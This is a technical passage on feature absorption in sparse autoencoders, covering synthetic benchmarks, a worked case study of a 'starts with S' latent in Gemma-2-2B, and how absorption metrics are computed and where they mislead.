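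With both features at full strength, the two activations in this compromise add up to 1.49, only slightly more than the 1.41 for full absorption and well below the 2 for separate latents. The weak activations also make detection depend on the cut-off. At strengths 1.00 and 0.90, the general latent counts as detecting the parent if the cut-off is zero, but not if it is 0.5.

The second variation is the 95-to-5 split from the previous section, in which the child sometimes occurs alone. Absorption is weaker here and depends on the L1 penalty. In an earlier run of this variation, the general latent fired at 0.61 with an L1 coefficient of 0.005 and did not fire on such inputs at all with a coefficient of 0.02.

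Anyone repeating this variation will probably need to adjust the coefficient, because the one listed in the paper is far too small to account for the result. By the earlier formula, a coefficient of 0.005 gives $\delta \approx 0.05$, which is closer to the observed value of about a third but still well below it.

The child's latent behaves oddly in this variation, firing more weakly when the child is alone (0.95) than when the parent is there too (1.05). At the higher penalty the difference was larger, 0.70 against 1.40, and the researchers had no explanation for it. The geometry suggests one. The latent's decoder column contains some of the parent's direction, so when the child is alone, the latent writes a parent that isn't there. Firing more weakly reduces that error. If the column points along the child plus $\delta$ times the parent, the activation with the smallest error is

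$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}},$$

which is 0.95 for $\delta = 0.33$ and 0.71 for $\delta = 1$. Both values are very close to the measured ones.

The squared error on a lone child is then $\delta^2/(1+\delta^2)$, which never exceeds one half. The earlier calculation assumed $\delta^2$. The encoders in the proof can't make this adjustment, because it requires a negative bias and some weight on the parent's direction. When the encoder can make it and the columns have unit length, the penalty needed for full absorption at a 95-to-5 split falls from about 0.41 to about 0.08. A leaky hierarchy therefore does less to prevent absorption of the general latent than the simpler calculation suggested.

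Perpendicular features are another simplification, since a language model has more features than dimensions. To test whether absorption depends on this simplification, the researchers put ten features into nine dimensions and spread them as far apart as possible, so that each pair had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude. One feature was present in 25% of samples and each of the other nine in 5%, and one of those nine appeared only in samples that contained the first. With the L1 coefficient raised to 0.03, the same absorption appeared. The general latent's encoder also adjusted to cancel interference from the eight unrelated features. Forcing each latent to use the same direction for its encoder and decoder removed the absorption.

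The last variation, the BatchTopK experiment described earlier, drops the L1 penalty and shows the same pattern in the weights. Chanin and colleagues used twelve features there because TopK methods work badly on very small problems. If $k$ is too large, the SAE doesn't learn the right features even without a hierarchy. They give $k = 2$ in the text but 12 in a figure caption. The value is almost certainly 2, because $k = 12$ would impose no limit on an SAE with one latent per feature.

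Zhang and colleagues used synthetic data to test their different notion of absorption, in which several children collapse into one shared direction. In their data, each child consists of the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$ that is unique to it. With $k$ children present and a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, one shared latent is cheaper than $k$ separate ones when

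$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings tested, but this test only computes the loss of each option on sampled data and involves no training. The stronger evidence comes from trained TopK SAEs, which switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's unique parts.

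### The mismatch between encoder and decoder

All of Chanin and colleagues' absorbed solutions show the asymmetry described earlier, in which absorption changes the general latent's encoder and the child latent's decoder. In the two-feature model from the proof, the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ for both latents, which is 1 without absorption ($\delta = 0$) and about 0.71 with full absorption ($\delta = 1$).

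Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry could help detect absorption. The test would be convenient because it requires only the SAE's weights, not labels or a probe. But the asymmetry is small when absorption is partial. At $\delta = 0.33$ the cosine is still 0.95, even though the general latent has lost a third of its activation.

The mismatch between encoder and decoder is even fainter in real SAEs. In most of the cases that Chanin and colleagues detected in language models, the absorbing latent's cosine with the probe was only about 0.05 to 0.15. If such a latent's encoder matched its decoder except for lacking the component along the probe direction, the cosine between the two would be about 0.99. That difference would be hard to notice among the others in a trained SAE.

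Some of those differences have nothing to do with hierarchy. In the ten-feature experiment, the general latent's encoder moved away from its decoder partly because this cancelled interference from unrelated features. The same can happen in any SAE trained on overlapping features, so a low cosine similarity between encoder and decoder doesn't establish absorption. A more specific test would be to look for a pair of latents in which the first latent's encoder subtracts the second's concept and the second latent's decoder adds the first's concept.

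A high cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions doesn't show that the latent is clean, either. In their later work on feature hedging, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on the same kind of parent and child. Because there was no second latent to represent the child, the SAE mixed some of the child's direction into the parent's latent. The child's share was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder, so the two directions agreed even though the latent was wrong. With a second latent, the same data would have produced absorption, so whether the asymmetry appears depends partly on the SAE's width.

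Zhang and colleagues found a median encoder–decoder cosine of 0.94 among the latents they studied at layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and took it as evidence against hedging. This interpretation appears to be backwards, because hedging affects the encoder and decoder directions alike and so would produce a high cosine. The figure doesn't rule out partial absorption either, since in the two-feature model a cosine of 0.94 corresponds to $\delta \approx 0.36$.

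### A larger benchmark with known features

Synthetic data with four features can show that absorption happens, but not how well an SAE performs on thousands of overlapping hierarchies. Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption in a small synthetic tree of features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scaled the approach up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15, and each sample contains about 34 features. The features' base rates range from 0.05% to 40%.

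Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies. They form 128 trees, each with one root feature and three levels below it, and every parent has four children. That makes $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ features per tree and 10,880 in all. The other 5,504 features have no parent or children.

To create a sample, the generator first draws a tentative set of features, some of them weakly correlated. It then turns off every child whose parent is absent, keeps at most one child per parent, and scales the child's strength with the parent's. These rules would make children rarer than intended, so the generator raises their initial probabilities. Children of the same parent therefore never occur together, like different words that start with S, and absorption by several children adds up most easily in this case.

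Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. The most common features are nearest the roots, so an SAE that learned the 4,096 most common ones would cover the top three levels of every tree but only 1,408 of the 8,192 features at the bottom.

The benchmark scores SAEs in two main ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosines between the latents' decoder directions and those features. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction. Absorption lowers both scores, but through different latents. In the four-feature experiment, the general latent would have a cosine of 1 but an F1 score of only 0.89, because it misses a fifth of the parent's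 occurrences. The child's latent would lower the MCC, with a cosine of 0.71.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that each smaller one must reconstruct the input by itself, had the best MCC and F1 scores despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 score peaked at about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed nearly equally. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but scored poorly on MCC and F1. The ranking was the same in a test on deeper trees, with two children per parent and six levels below the root. Standard L1 SAEs did badly on every measure in that test.

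Linear probes trained with labels on the same activations reached a mean F1 score of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, well above even the best SAE. The activations therefore contain this information in linear form, but the SAEs fail to separate it.

It is unclear how much of the gap absorption causes. An SAE with too few latents will also hedge, and interference between overlapping features causes separate errors. The published variations change the depth of the hierarchy but never remove it, so they don't isolate the hierarchy's effect. The comparison may also favor Matryoshka SAEs, because their smallest nested dictionary had 128 latents, exactly the number of trees in both versions of the hierarchy. Nobody has reported whether this match affects the results.

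MCC and F1 can also diverge. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same synthetic data, and their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. For most architectures, F1 fell once L0 exceeded its best value, while MCC stayed high. A dictionary can therefore contain good directions even when its latents fire at the wrong times.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce the ranking of architectures in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran four architectures on the benchmark with the settings from their own synthetic experiments, and scored feature recovery by the mean maximum cosine similarity between true and learned features.

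| Architecture | Recovery at $k = 20$ | Recovery at $k = 100$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Here Matryoshka SAEs came last. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two studies used different training settings and recovery measures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK. But BatchTopK and JumpReLU also did much worse here than one would expect from the 0.56 to 0.79 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found. Training details probably matter at least as much as architecture on this benchmark.

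### When an SAE doesn't find the features at all

The L1 SAEs that Plascencia trained on a middle-sized problem neither recovered all the features nor merged a parent feature with its child. The results, from September 2026, show how far these SAEs were from the solutions in the toy experiments.

The main experiment had 200 training runs, with 256 or 512 latents, penalties from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$, and between none and all of the features in parent–child pairs. Plascencia counted a feature as matched if it had a latent of its own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches (0.42%) occurred. A typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity between about 0.5 and 0.7. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase.

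Doubling the number of updates made almost no difference, moving the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729 in the setting with the best alignment. A standard optimiser that trains on small batches reached the same plateau 64 times faster. Doubling the number of latents to 512 helped somewhat, raising the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% at the one penalty where Plascencia compared the two widths.

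The three synthetic tests differ greatly in difficulty.

| | Four-feature experiment | SynthSAEBench | Plascencia's 200 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features | 4 | 16,384 | 256 |
| Dimensions | 50 | 768 | 64 |
| Features present on average | 0.4 | 34 | 4 to 8 |
| Latents in the SAE | 4 | 4,096 | 256 or 512 |
| Latents active on average | about 0.4 | 15 to 45 | about 75 to 123 |

The last row probably matters most. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, but Plascencia's SAEs had not found a sparse description to begin with: counting even tiny activations, they used at least ten times as many latents as there were features present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoided this by adjusting the penalty during training until the SAE reached a chosen L0.

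Interference was also stronger. Two random directions in $D$ dimensions have an average squared cosine of $1/D$, so eight features present in 64 dimensions interfere with a readout about three times as much as 34 features in 768 dimensions. The features in the four-feature experiment don't interfere at all.

Plascencia's definition of a merge would also exclude mild absorption. It requires the latent to have a cosine of at most 0.9 with each of the two features, which in the two-feature model means a $\delta$ of at least 0.48. It would include the absorption under the strict hierarchy in the four-feature experiment but not in the 95-to-5 variation, where $\delta$ was about 0.33.

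The four-feature experiment still holds, but these results limit how far it generalises. Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered every feature when there was no hierarchy, so the hierarchy must have caused the later failure. Plascencia's SAEs did not recover every feature even without a hierarchy, and increasing the share of nested pairs made little difference.

A fair test of hierarchy at this scale would also need to hold the child's frequency constant, as the four-feature experiment does. In Plascencia's data, an unnested feature appears in 1 in 32 samples but a nested child in only 1 in 1,024, so increasing the nesting also makes many features rarer. Plascencia lists a frequency-matched control as a next step.

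## Checking a single latent for missing cases

In a real language model, a set of labelled words has to take the place of the known features used in the synthetic experiments. Chanin and colleagues used words labelled by first letter, and their most detailed case is the "starts with S" latent that misses "short". It is latent 6510 in a Gemma Scope SAE trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59.

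### What a dashboard leaves out

People usually learn about a latent from its dashboard, a page that shows the inputs that activate it most strongly. The dashboard for latent 6510 on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dashboards for public SAEs, draws on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. The latent fires on 1.711% of these tokens, or about 81,000 times, and a reader might look at a few dozen of those firings.

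Even reading all 81,000 firings would not reveal the missing case, because the list includes only text on which the latent fired. Someone who already suspected "short" could test that word directly, but nothing on the page gives a reason to suspect it.

The dashboard also lists the output tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most. For latent 6510, the top ten all start with S, among them "SPS", "Snyder" and "SBATCH". The list is good evidence of which tokens the latent promotes, but absorption doesn't change the general latent's decoder, so the list would look the same if no cases were missing. The page's automatic description, which GPT-4o mini wrote, describes the latent as references to scientific theories or methods and doesn't mention the letter S.

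Top-activating examples misled researchers before SAEs became common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron whose top-activating sentences suggested a different meaning in each of three datasets.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for misses without labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples, so the failures were not due to poor imitations.

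However, ten texts are too few to reliably find a gap like the one at "short". If a latent misses 5% of S-words, ten independently chosen S-words will all activate it about 60% of the time. A low score also doesn't show why the latent missed those words, because absorption is only one possible cause.

### From labelled words to a suspicious one

The first step is to check that the model can answer correctly. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word and the same phrase without the letter. The model names the first letter well regardless of token length, although it gets worse at spelling whole tokens as they get longer.

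They recorded the layer 3 activation at the new word's token rather than at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. They trained each letter's probe on 80% of the tokens and used the other 20% for all later tests.

The second step is to find the latent whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the probe. For each letter, one or two latents stood out clearly. Selecting the latent with a $k$-sparse probe at $k = 1$ gave nearly identical results. For S, the selected latent is 6510, which detects S-words with an F1 score of 0.81.

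An F1 score of 0.81 allows for many misses but doesn't determine how many. Recall would be 68% if precision were perfect, and higher if precision were lower. The score also doesn't show which words the latent misses. Because the test set is a list of tokens rather than running text, missing a common word lowers the score no more than missing a rare one.

The third step is to list the S-words that the probe classifies correctly but on which latent 6510 does not fire. The token "short", with a leading space, is one example. In a sample prompt with a series of S-words, latent 6510 fired on every one except "short".

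### What fires instead

The fourth step is to find out which latent, if any, supplies the missing direction. Let $u$ be the probe direction scaled to length 1, $f_i$ the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $e$ the SAE's reconstruction error. The amount of "starts with S" in the activation $a$ then splits exactly into

$$a\cdot u = \sum_i f_i\,(d_i\cdot u) + b_{\text{dec}}\cdot u + e\cdot u.$$

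Each latent contributes its activation times the component of its decoder column along the probe direction. If decoder columns have length 1, that component is the cosine between the two directions.

On "short", the latent to look at is number 1085, which fires on variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT". Its cosine with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, which must therefore be around 0.6. But latent 1085 also fires about five times as strongly. (Chanin and colleagues make this comparison for the token "short" itself, where latent 6510 is silent, so they presumably mean its usual strength on other S-words.) Taking that usual strength as 1 gives the following:

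| | Latent 6510 on other S-words | Latent 1085 on "short" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 1 | about 5 |
| Cosine with the probe | about 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Contribution to "starts with S" | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

Latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, so anyone who ranked latents by cosine alone would probably dismiss it. It writes about eight times as much in other directions as along the probe. In the two-feature model, a fully absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent, because parent and child are equally strong. But 0.12 is still well above chance, because two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. *SAEBench* (2025), a later benchmark, uses projections onto a probe in its automated absorption score.

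It also helps to check where else the substitute fires. Zhang and colleagues, in their geometric account of concepts, examined another "starts with S" latent, number 3477 in a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents. It missed 682 test tokens that start with S, and latent 2108 had absorbed 306 of them. But only 56% of the tokens that activate latent 2108 start with S. The rest contain "st" somewhere else, as "isStatic" does, so this latent represents the letters "st" rather than a kind of S-word.

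Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorbing latents are not children of the latents they replace, since none of the 7,067 they found fires only where the general latent does. That result is almost guaranteed, because a latent counts as absorbing only if it fires where the general latent doesn't. They also found that about half of the tokens that activate absorbing latents don't start with the letter in question, which is more informative. The strict hierarchy in the proof therefore fits "short" better than it fits "st".

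### Testing whether the model uses it

So far, the evidence is only that latent 1085 writes some of the "starts with S" direction. The fifth step is to test whether the model relies on it when it names the letter. This requires a measure of how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Chanin and colleagues used the logit difference

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l\neq y} g_l,$$

where $g_l$ is the logit, the model's raw score for letter $l$ as the next token, and $y$ is the correct letter. The sum runs over the other 25 letters. Differences between logits equal differences between log-probabilities, so $m$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the correct letter is than the geometric mean of the others.

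Averaging the wrong letters' logits can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose one wrong letter's logit rises by 12 and draws level with the correct one. The model now gives both letters the same probability, yet $m$ falls by only $12/25 = 0.48$. Subtracting the highest wrong logit instead of the mean would give a difference of 0, which shows the tie. Chanin and colleagues tried both versions on layers 0 to 3 and found nearly the same pattern of absorption, with slightly lower rates for the mean.

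To ablate a latent, they insert the SAE into the model and add back its reconstruction error, so that the insertion alone changes nothing. They then set the latent's activation to zero at the word's token, which subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation vector, and compute $m$ again. Their text and pseudocode give the effect opposite signs, so their figures are easiest to read as the size of the drop in $m$.

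The effect is above 6 for latent 1085 on "short" and well below 0.5 for every other latent. A drop of 6 makes the letter S about 400 times less likely relative to the geometric mean of the other letters. Ablating latent 6510 has no effect here because its activation is already zero.

This result rules out the possibility that latent 1085 fires on "short" without playing any part in the spelling. But the ablation removes everything the latent writes, including whatever identifies the word, and without that information the model can't be expected to spell it. The latent also fires strongly, so the ablation deletes a large vector, which might disrupt the model whatever the vector's content.

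Chanin and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation after projecting the probe direction out of latent 1085, so that it removes only

$$f_i\,\bigl(d_i - (d_i\cdot u)\,u\bigr).$$

Since $0.12^2 = 0.0144$, this deletes 98.6% of the squared length of the original vector. Latent 1085 no longer had a significant effect, although the deletion should have done nearly as much damage as before if the effect depended on the vector's size or the word's identity. The model could still name the letter from what remained, which included the small component along the probe.

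Chanin and colleagues conclude that this component is responsible for the model's behaviour, which goes slightly further than the two ablations support. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example of the problem, in which a model stores the same quantity in two coordinates. If latent 1085 wrote the first letter both along the probe and along another direction that later layers can read, the full ablation would delete both copies, while the projected one would leave the copy along the probe. This would produce the same results that Chanin and colleagues found.

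A third ablation would settle this by removing only the component along the probe, $f_i(d_i\cdot u)u$. If $m$ still fell by about 6, the model would depend on that component. Another useful control would project out a different letter's probe direction, which should leave the original effect of latent 1085 largely intact.

The vanished effect also calls for some caution, because a small effect doesn't always mean that the deleted part was unimportant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites evidence that when an ablation disables one part of a model, other parts that normally do little can take over. But to explain the result for "short", such a backup would have to work after the projected ablation and fail after the full one. Absorption seems a much more likely explanation.

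### Other reasons for a miss

Absorption explains the miss at "short", but it doesn't always explain most of a latent's misses. In Zhang and colleagues' SAEs, it accounted for only 19% of the tokens that a letter's main latent missed. Some very sparse ReLU SAEs had no latent for the letter, so there was nothing to absorb. For latent 3477, which does track its letter, absorption accounted for 486 of 682 misses (71%).

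Ordinary splitting is the easiest alternative to check. If a companion latent, such as one for uppercase words, covers the missing cases, adding it to a $k$-sparse probe should raise the F1 score noticeably. In Chanin and colleagues' test, the second "starts with L" latent raised F1 by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. A latent for the word "short" can't raise the score much, because it corrects only a few tokens.

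A threshold set too high is harder to tell apart from absorption. Latent 6510 belongs to a JumpReLU SAE, so it can output zero even when its input is positive. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, measure this input before the threshold is applied and separate latents whose input is within one threshold of zero from those whose input is clearly negative.

The general latent's encoder subtracts the child's direction, but in the two-feature model, full absorption lowers the latent's input only to zero, not to a clearly negative value. A JumpReLU latent stops firing even before its input reaches zero. An input near zero is therefore compatible with both explanations.

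The sum over latents in the fourth step better distinguishes a threshold problem from absorption. If the threshold alone caused the miss, no other latent supplies the missing part of the "starts with S" direction, so that part ends up in the reconstruction error $e$. With absorption, another latent supplies it and the error stays small. Lowering the threshold slightly is a second check, since it should recover missed S-words of all kinds if the threshold was the problem.

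Latents also fail to fire for reasons nobody has identified. Bolik and colleagues compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in Gemma 3 270M, another small Google model, and found that added adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents that had fired on the noun. They doubt that absorption is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce it, showed broadly similar losses. Testing a missed word in several contexts is therefore worthwhile. If the latent fires on "short" in some sentences and not in others, an exception specific to that word is a poor explanation for the misses.

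Sometimes the model itself represents the concept only weakly. Zhang and colleagues found this with Indonesian verbs that begin with certain prefixes. The probe classified the verbs correctly and the letter's latent missed them, but other latents had absorbed only 1 of 84 verbs in one group and 6 of 243 in another. A correct answer from the probe is therefore not enough to show absorption, and a check should also compare the size of $a\cdot u$ with its size on other words with the same first letter. "Short" seems to pass this test, since latent 1085 alone contributes about as much as latent 6510 does on other words.

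If the model's answer stays the same after the probe direction is projected out of the whole activation, that is weak evidence of a missing concept, because other directions can still carry the information. In small models trained on tasks such as tracking bracket depth, Jiang found that a new probe fitted after the projection recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. Jiang instead removes one probe direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, and compares the damage with that from removing equally many random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the probe directions reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, against under 3% for the random directions.

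Finally, the probe may have learned something other than the intended concept. A flexible enough classifier can memorise its training words. A common check, explained in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), is to retrain it on random labels and compare the scores. Testing on held-out tokens already guards against most memorisation, though variants of a word, such as "short" and "Short", may fall on opposite sides of the split.

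Testing a probe on held-out tokens doesn't rule out that it has learned a neighbouring concept, such as an S near the start of the word instead of at the very start. Testing it on words like "estate" and "island" would expose that error. For "short", the ablation gives some independent support because it is scored on the model's own answer and doesn't use the probe's classification.

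## Computing an absorption score for a whole dictionary

Checking the single word "short" took five steps and a fair amount of judgement. To compare dictionaries, researchers have to run a similar check on thousands of words, using fixed rules instead of judgement. Chanin and colleagues published such rules in 2024 and called the result the absorption rate. SAEBench replaced it in 2025 with a score that gives partial credit and needs no ablation. Both scores describe a whole dictionary only loosely, because they test 26 concepts, one per letter, and leave out most of the latents.

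### The original absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues compute the rate for each letter as follows:

1. Find the main latents. Train a linear probe with an L1 penalty on the activations of all the latents, keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and train an ordinary probe on those $k$ alone. Start with $k = 1$ and increase it one at a time. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, the new latent joins the main latents as part of a feature split.
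2. Find the misses. These are the test tokens that the linear probe on the model's own activations classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200 misses, draw 200 at random.
3. For each miss, estimate how far ablating each latent would lower $m$, the logit of the correct letter minus the mean logit of the other letters.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent's effect by at least 1.0.
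5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter (its true positives).

Exact ablation in step 3 would require a separate run of the model for every active latent on every missed token. Chanin and colleagues instead use integrated gradients, which approximates all of these ablations together. The method raises the latents from zero to their actual values in $T$ small steps, measures the slope of $m$ with respect to each latent at every step, and multiplies the average slope by the latent's activation:

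$$\text{effect}_i \approx f_i \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{(t/T)\,f}.$$

The compute required then depends on the number of steps, not on the number of active latents. The estimate is exact if $m$ is linear in the latents, but it can be inaccurate when the effect of one latent depends on whether another is active.

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S-words, the main latent misses 320 of them, and 90 of the 200 sampled misses pass both tests in step 4. The estimated number of absorbed tokens is $(90/200) \times 320 = 144$, so the absorption rate is 14.4%. The rate cannot exceed 32%, the share of tokens that the main latent misses.

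The denominator matters when comparing figures from different papers. Dividing by the misses would have given 45% for the same SAE. The 71% that Zhang and colleagues found for one "starts with S" latent was a share of misses, so it can't be compared with an absorption rate.

### What each threshold does

Chanin and colleagues chose the three thresholds by inspecting cases by hand. They give a range for each within which they expect similar results.

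| Threshold | Value | Range with similar results | Effect of lowering it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in F1 score for a split | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | More latents count as main latents |
| Cosine with the probe | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 | Less aligned latents can count as absorbing |
| Lead in ablation effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 | Less dominant latents can count as absorbing |

The F1 threshold separates harmless splitting from absorption. For the "starts with L" split, any threshold in the stated range includes the second latent and excludes all later ones.

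The number of tokens a new latent must recover to count as a split depends on how common the letter is. With perfect precision, raising the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.84 takes recall from 68% to 72%, so the latent has to recover a little over 4% of the letter's tokens. For a letter with 3,000 test tokens, that is about 130 tokens, far more than the variants of one word. For a rare letter with 100 test tokens, it is four or five, so a latent for a single word with several spellings could pass as a split and not be counted as absorption.

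Passing the cosine threshold is weak evidence by itself, because roughly one random direction in nine would exceed 0.025 in Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and colleagues describe the threshold mainly as a quick filter to avoid running ablations on latents that are clearly unrelated to the letter.

The result therefore depends mostly on the ablation test. Because $m$ is on a logarithmic scale, a lead of 1.0 means that removing the top latent cuts the relative odds of the correct letter by a factor 2.7 times as large as removing the runner-up does. The range from 0.5 to 3.0 corresponds to multiples from 1.6 to 20. "Short" passes at any threshold in this range, because latent 1085 led by more than 5. Whether tokens with smaller leads pass will depend on the threshold chosen. The stated range is a judgement about typical cases and is not based on a published table of rates at different thresholds.

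### Absorption that the original rate leaves out

In the original paper, Chanin and colleagues set out to show that absorption happens in real SAEs, so their rate counts only clear cases. They expect it to underestimate the true amount.

The score omits some cases, including partial absorption. If a main latent fires at even a hundredth of its usual strength, the token does not count as a miss and never reaches the ablation step. For a letter with several split latents, a faint response from any of them is enough to exclude the token.

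The rate also leaves out tokens on which several latents carry the letter information. Suppose ablating one latent lowers $m$ by 3.0 and ablating another lowers it by 2.6. Together the two may carry nearly all of the letter information, but the rate doesn't count the token because the first latent's lead is only 0.4.

The method stops working in later layers, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter from the word's token to the end of the prompt, where it answers. In Gemma-2-2B this happens at around layer 18, and ablating a latent at the word's token after that point hardly changes the answer. The measured rate would be close to zero in the last eight of the model's 26 layers regardless of how much absorption they contained, so Chanin and colleagues report it only for layers 0 to 17.

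A further problem is that the rate depends on how well the model performs the spelling task. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Jakub Dvořák varied the number of solved examples in the prompt and corrupted some of them, which moved the model's first-letter accuracy between 0.53 and 0.97. The ablation-based rate rose with accuracy, from 0.011 to 0.030, although the SAE was the same throughout. A rate based on projections onto the probe stayed at about 0.60. The two levels are hard to compare, but the trends suggest that the ablation-based rate will make SAEs appear to have less absorption on a model that spells badly, which is a reason for caution in comparing it across models.

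### SAEBench's replacement

The appendix to the 2024 paper had sketched three changes to the score: measuring a latent's contribution by projection instead of ablation, counting cases where several latents absorb together, and counting cases where the main latents still fire weakly. *SAEBench* combines all three. David Chanin implemented the new score with Demian Till, who wrote the early forum post on "true features". In some of the SAEs they inspected, most cases of absorption involved a weakly firing main latent, several absorbing latents or both, so the original rate would have missed most of them.

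The new score uses the decomposition from the check on "short", with $u$ again the probe direction, $f_i$ a latent's activation and $d_i$ its decoder direction. For each token, define

$$A = a\cdot u, \qquad M = \sum_{i\in\text{main}} f_i\,(d_i\cdot u), \qquad O = \sum_{i\in\text{others}} f_i\,(d_i\cdot u).$$

$A$ is the amount of the letter's direction in the model's activation, $M$ is the amount contributed by the main latents, and $O$ is the amount contributed by other latents. A latent counts toward $O$ only if its contribution is positive and its cosine with the probe is at least $\tau_{ps}$. If more than $A_{\max}$ latents qualify, only the $A_{\max}$ largest contributions count. The main latents come from the same $k$-sparse procedure as before, with the same F1 threshold of 0.03 and $k$ up to 10.

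A token's absorption score is

$$\frac{O}{O + M}$$

provided that the probe classifies the token correctly, that $M < A$, and that $O/A$ is at least $\tau_{pa}$. If $M \ge A$ or $O/A$ is too small, the token scores zero. The SAE's score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Three tokens, each with a model projection of $A = 10$, show how this differs from the original rate.

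| | Main latents, $M$ | Other latents, $O$ | SAEBench score | Original rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main latents silent | 0 | 8 | $8/8 = 1.0$ | Absorbed if one latent dominates the ablation, otherwise not |
| Main latents weak | 2 | 6 | $6/8 = 0.75$ | Not absorbed |
| Main latents nearly complete | 9 | 1 | $1/10 = 0.1$ | Not absorbed |

The SAEBench score averages about 0.62 over these three tokens. The original rate is 0.33 if a single latent supplies most of the 8 on the first token and the model relies on that latent. If eight latents supply 1 each instead, the original rate will probably be zero, but the SAEBench score will be the same.

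In the two-feature model, the new score of a token that contains both parent and child equals $\delta$, the degree of absorption, because the general latent contributes $1-\delta$ of the parent's direction and the child's latent contributes $\delta$. The original rate would stay at zero until $\delta$ reached 1.

Without ablation, the score no longer checks whether the model uses what the other latents write, which is why Chanin and colleagues had kept ablation in the original rate. They also didn't consider either way of treating weak main latents better for every purpose. A rate that requires the main latents to be silent is more relevant to whether a latent works as a detector, because a weak activation may still be enough to detect the concept. A fraction gives a better idea of how much absorption the dictionary contains overall.

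### How the published settings can inflate the score

The SAEBench paper lists $\tau_{pa} = 0$, $\tau_{ps} = -1$ and $A_{\max}$ equal to the size of the dictionary. These values disable all three tests, because any positive amount passes a minimum share of zero, no cosine is below $-1$, and the number of absorbing latents can't exceed the size of the dictionary. The only remaining conditions are that the main latents contribute less than the model's projection and that the other latents' contributions are positive.

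This counts latents that have nothing to do with spelling. Suppose the main latent writes 9 of the 10 units on some token, and 80 unrelated latents are also active, each with activation 5. Their cosines with the probe are about the size expected by chance, half $+0.02$ and half $-0.02$. Each writes $0.1$ or $-0.1$ along the probe direction, so their contributions sum to zero. But the formula keeps the 40 positive contributions and drops the 40 negative ones, which gives $O = 4$ and a score of $4/13 \approx 0.31$ for a token with no absorption.

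A bad reconstruction can also be scored as absorption. If the main latents are inactive and the other latents contribute only 0.1 of the 10 units, the score is $0.1/0.1 = 1$, even though the SAE has failed to reconstruct the letter on this token and no latent has absorbed it. Requiring the other latents to contribute a minimum share of the 10 units, such as 40%, would set the score to zero.

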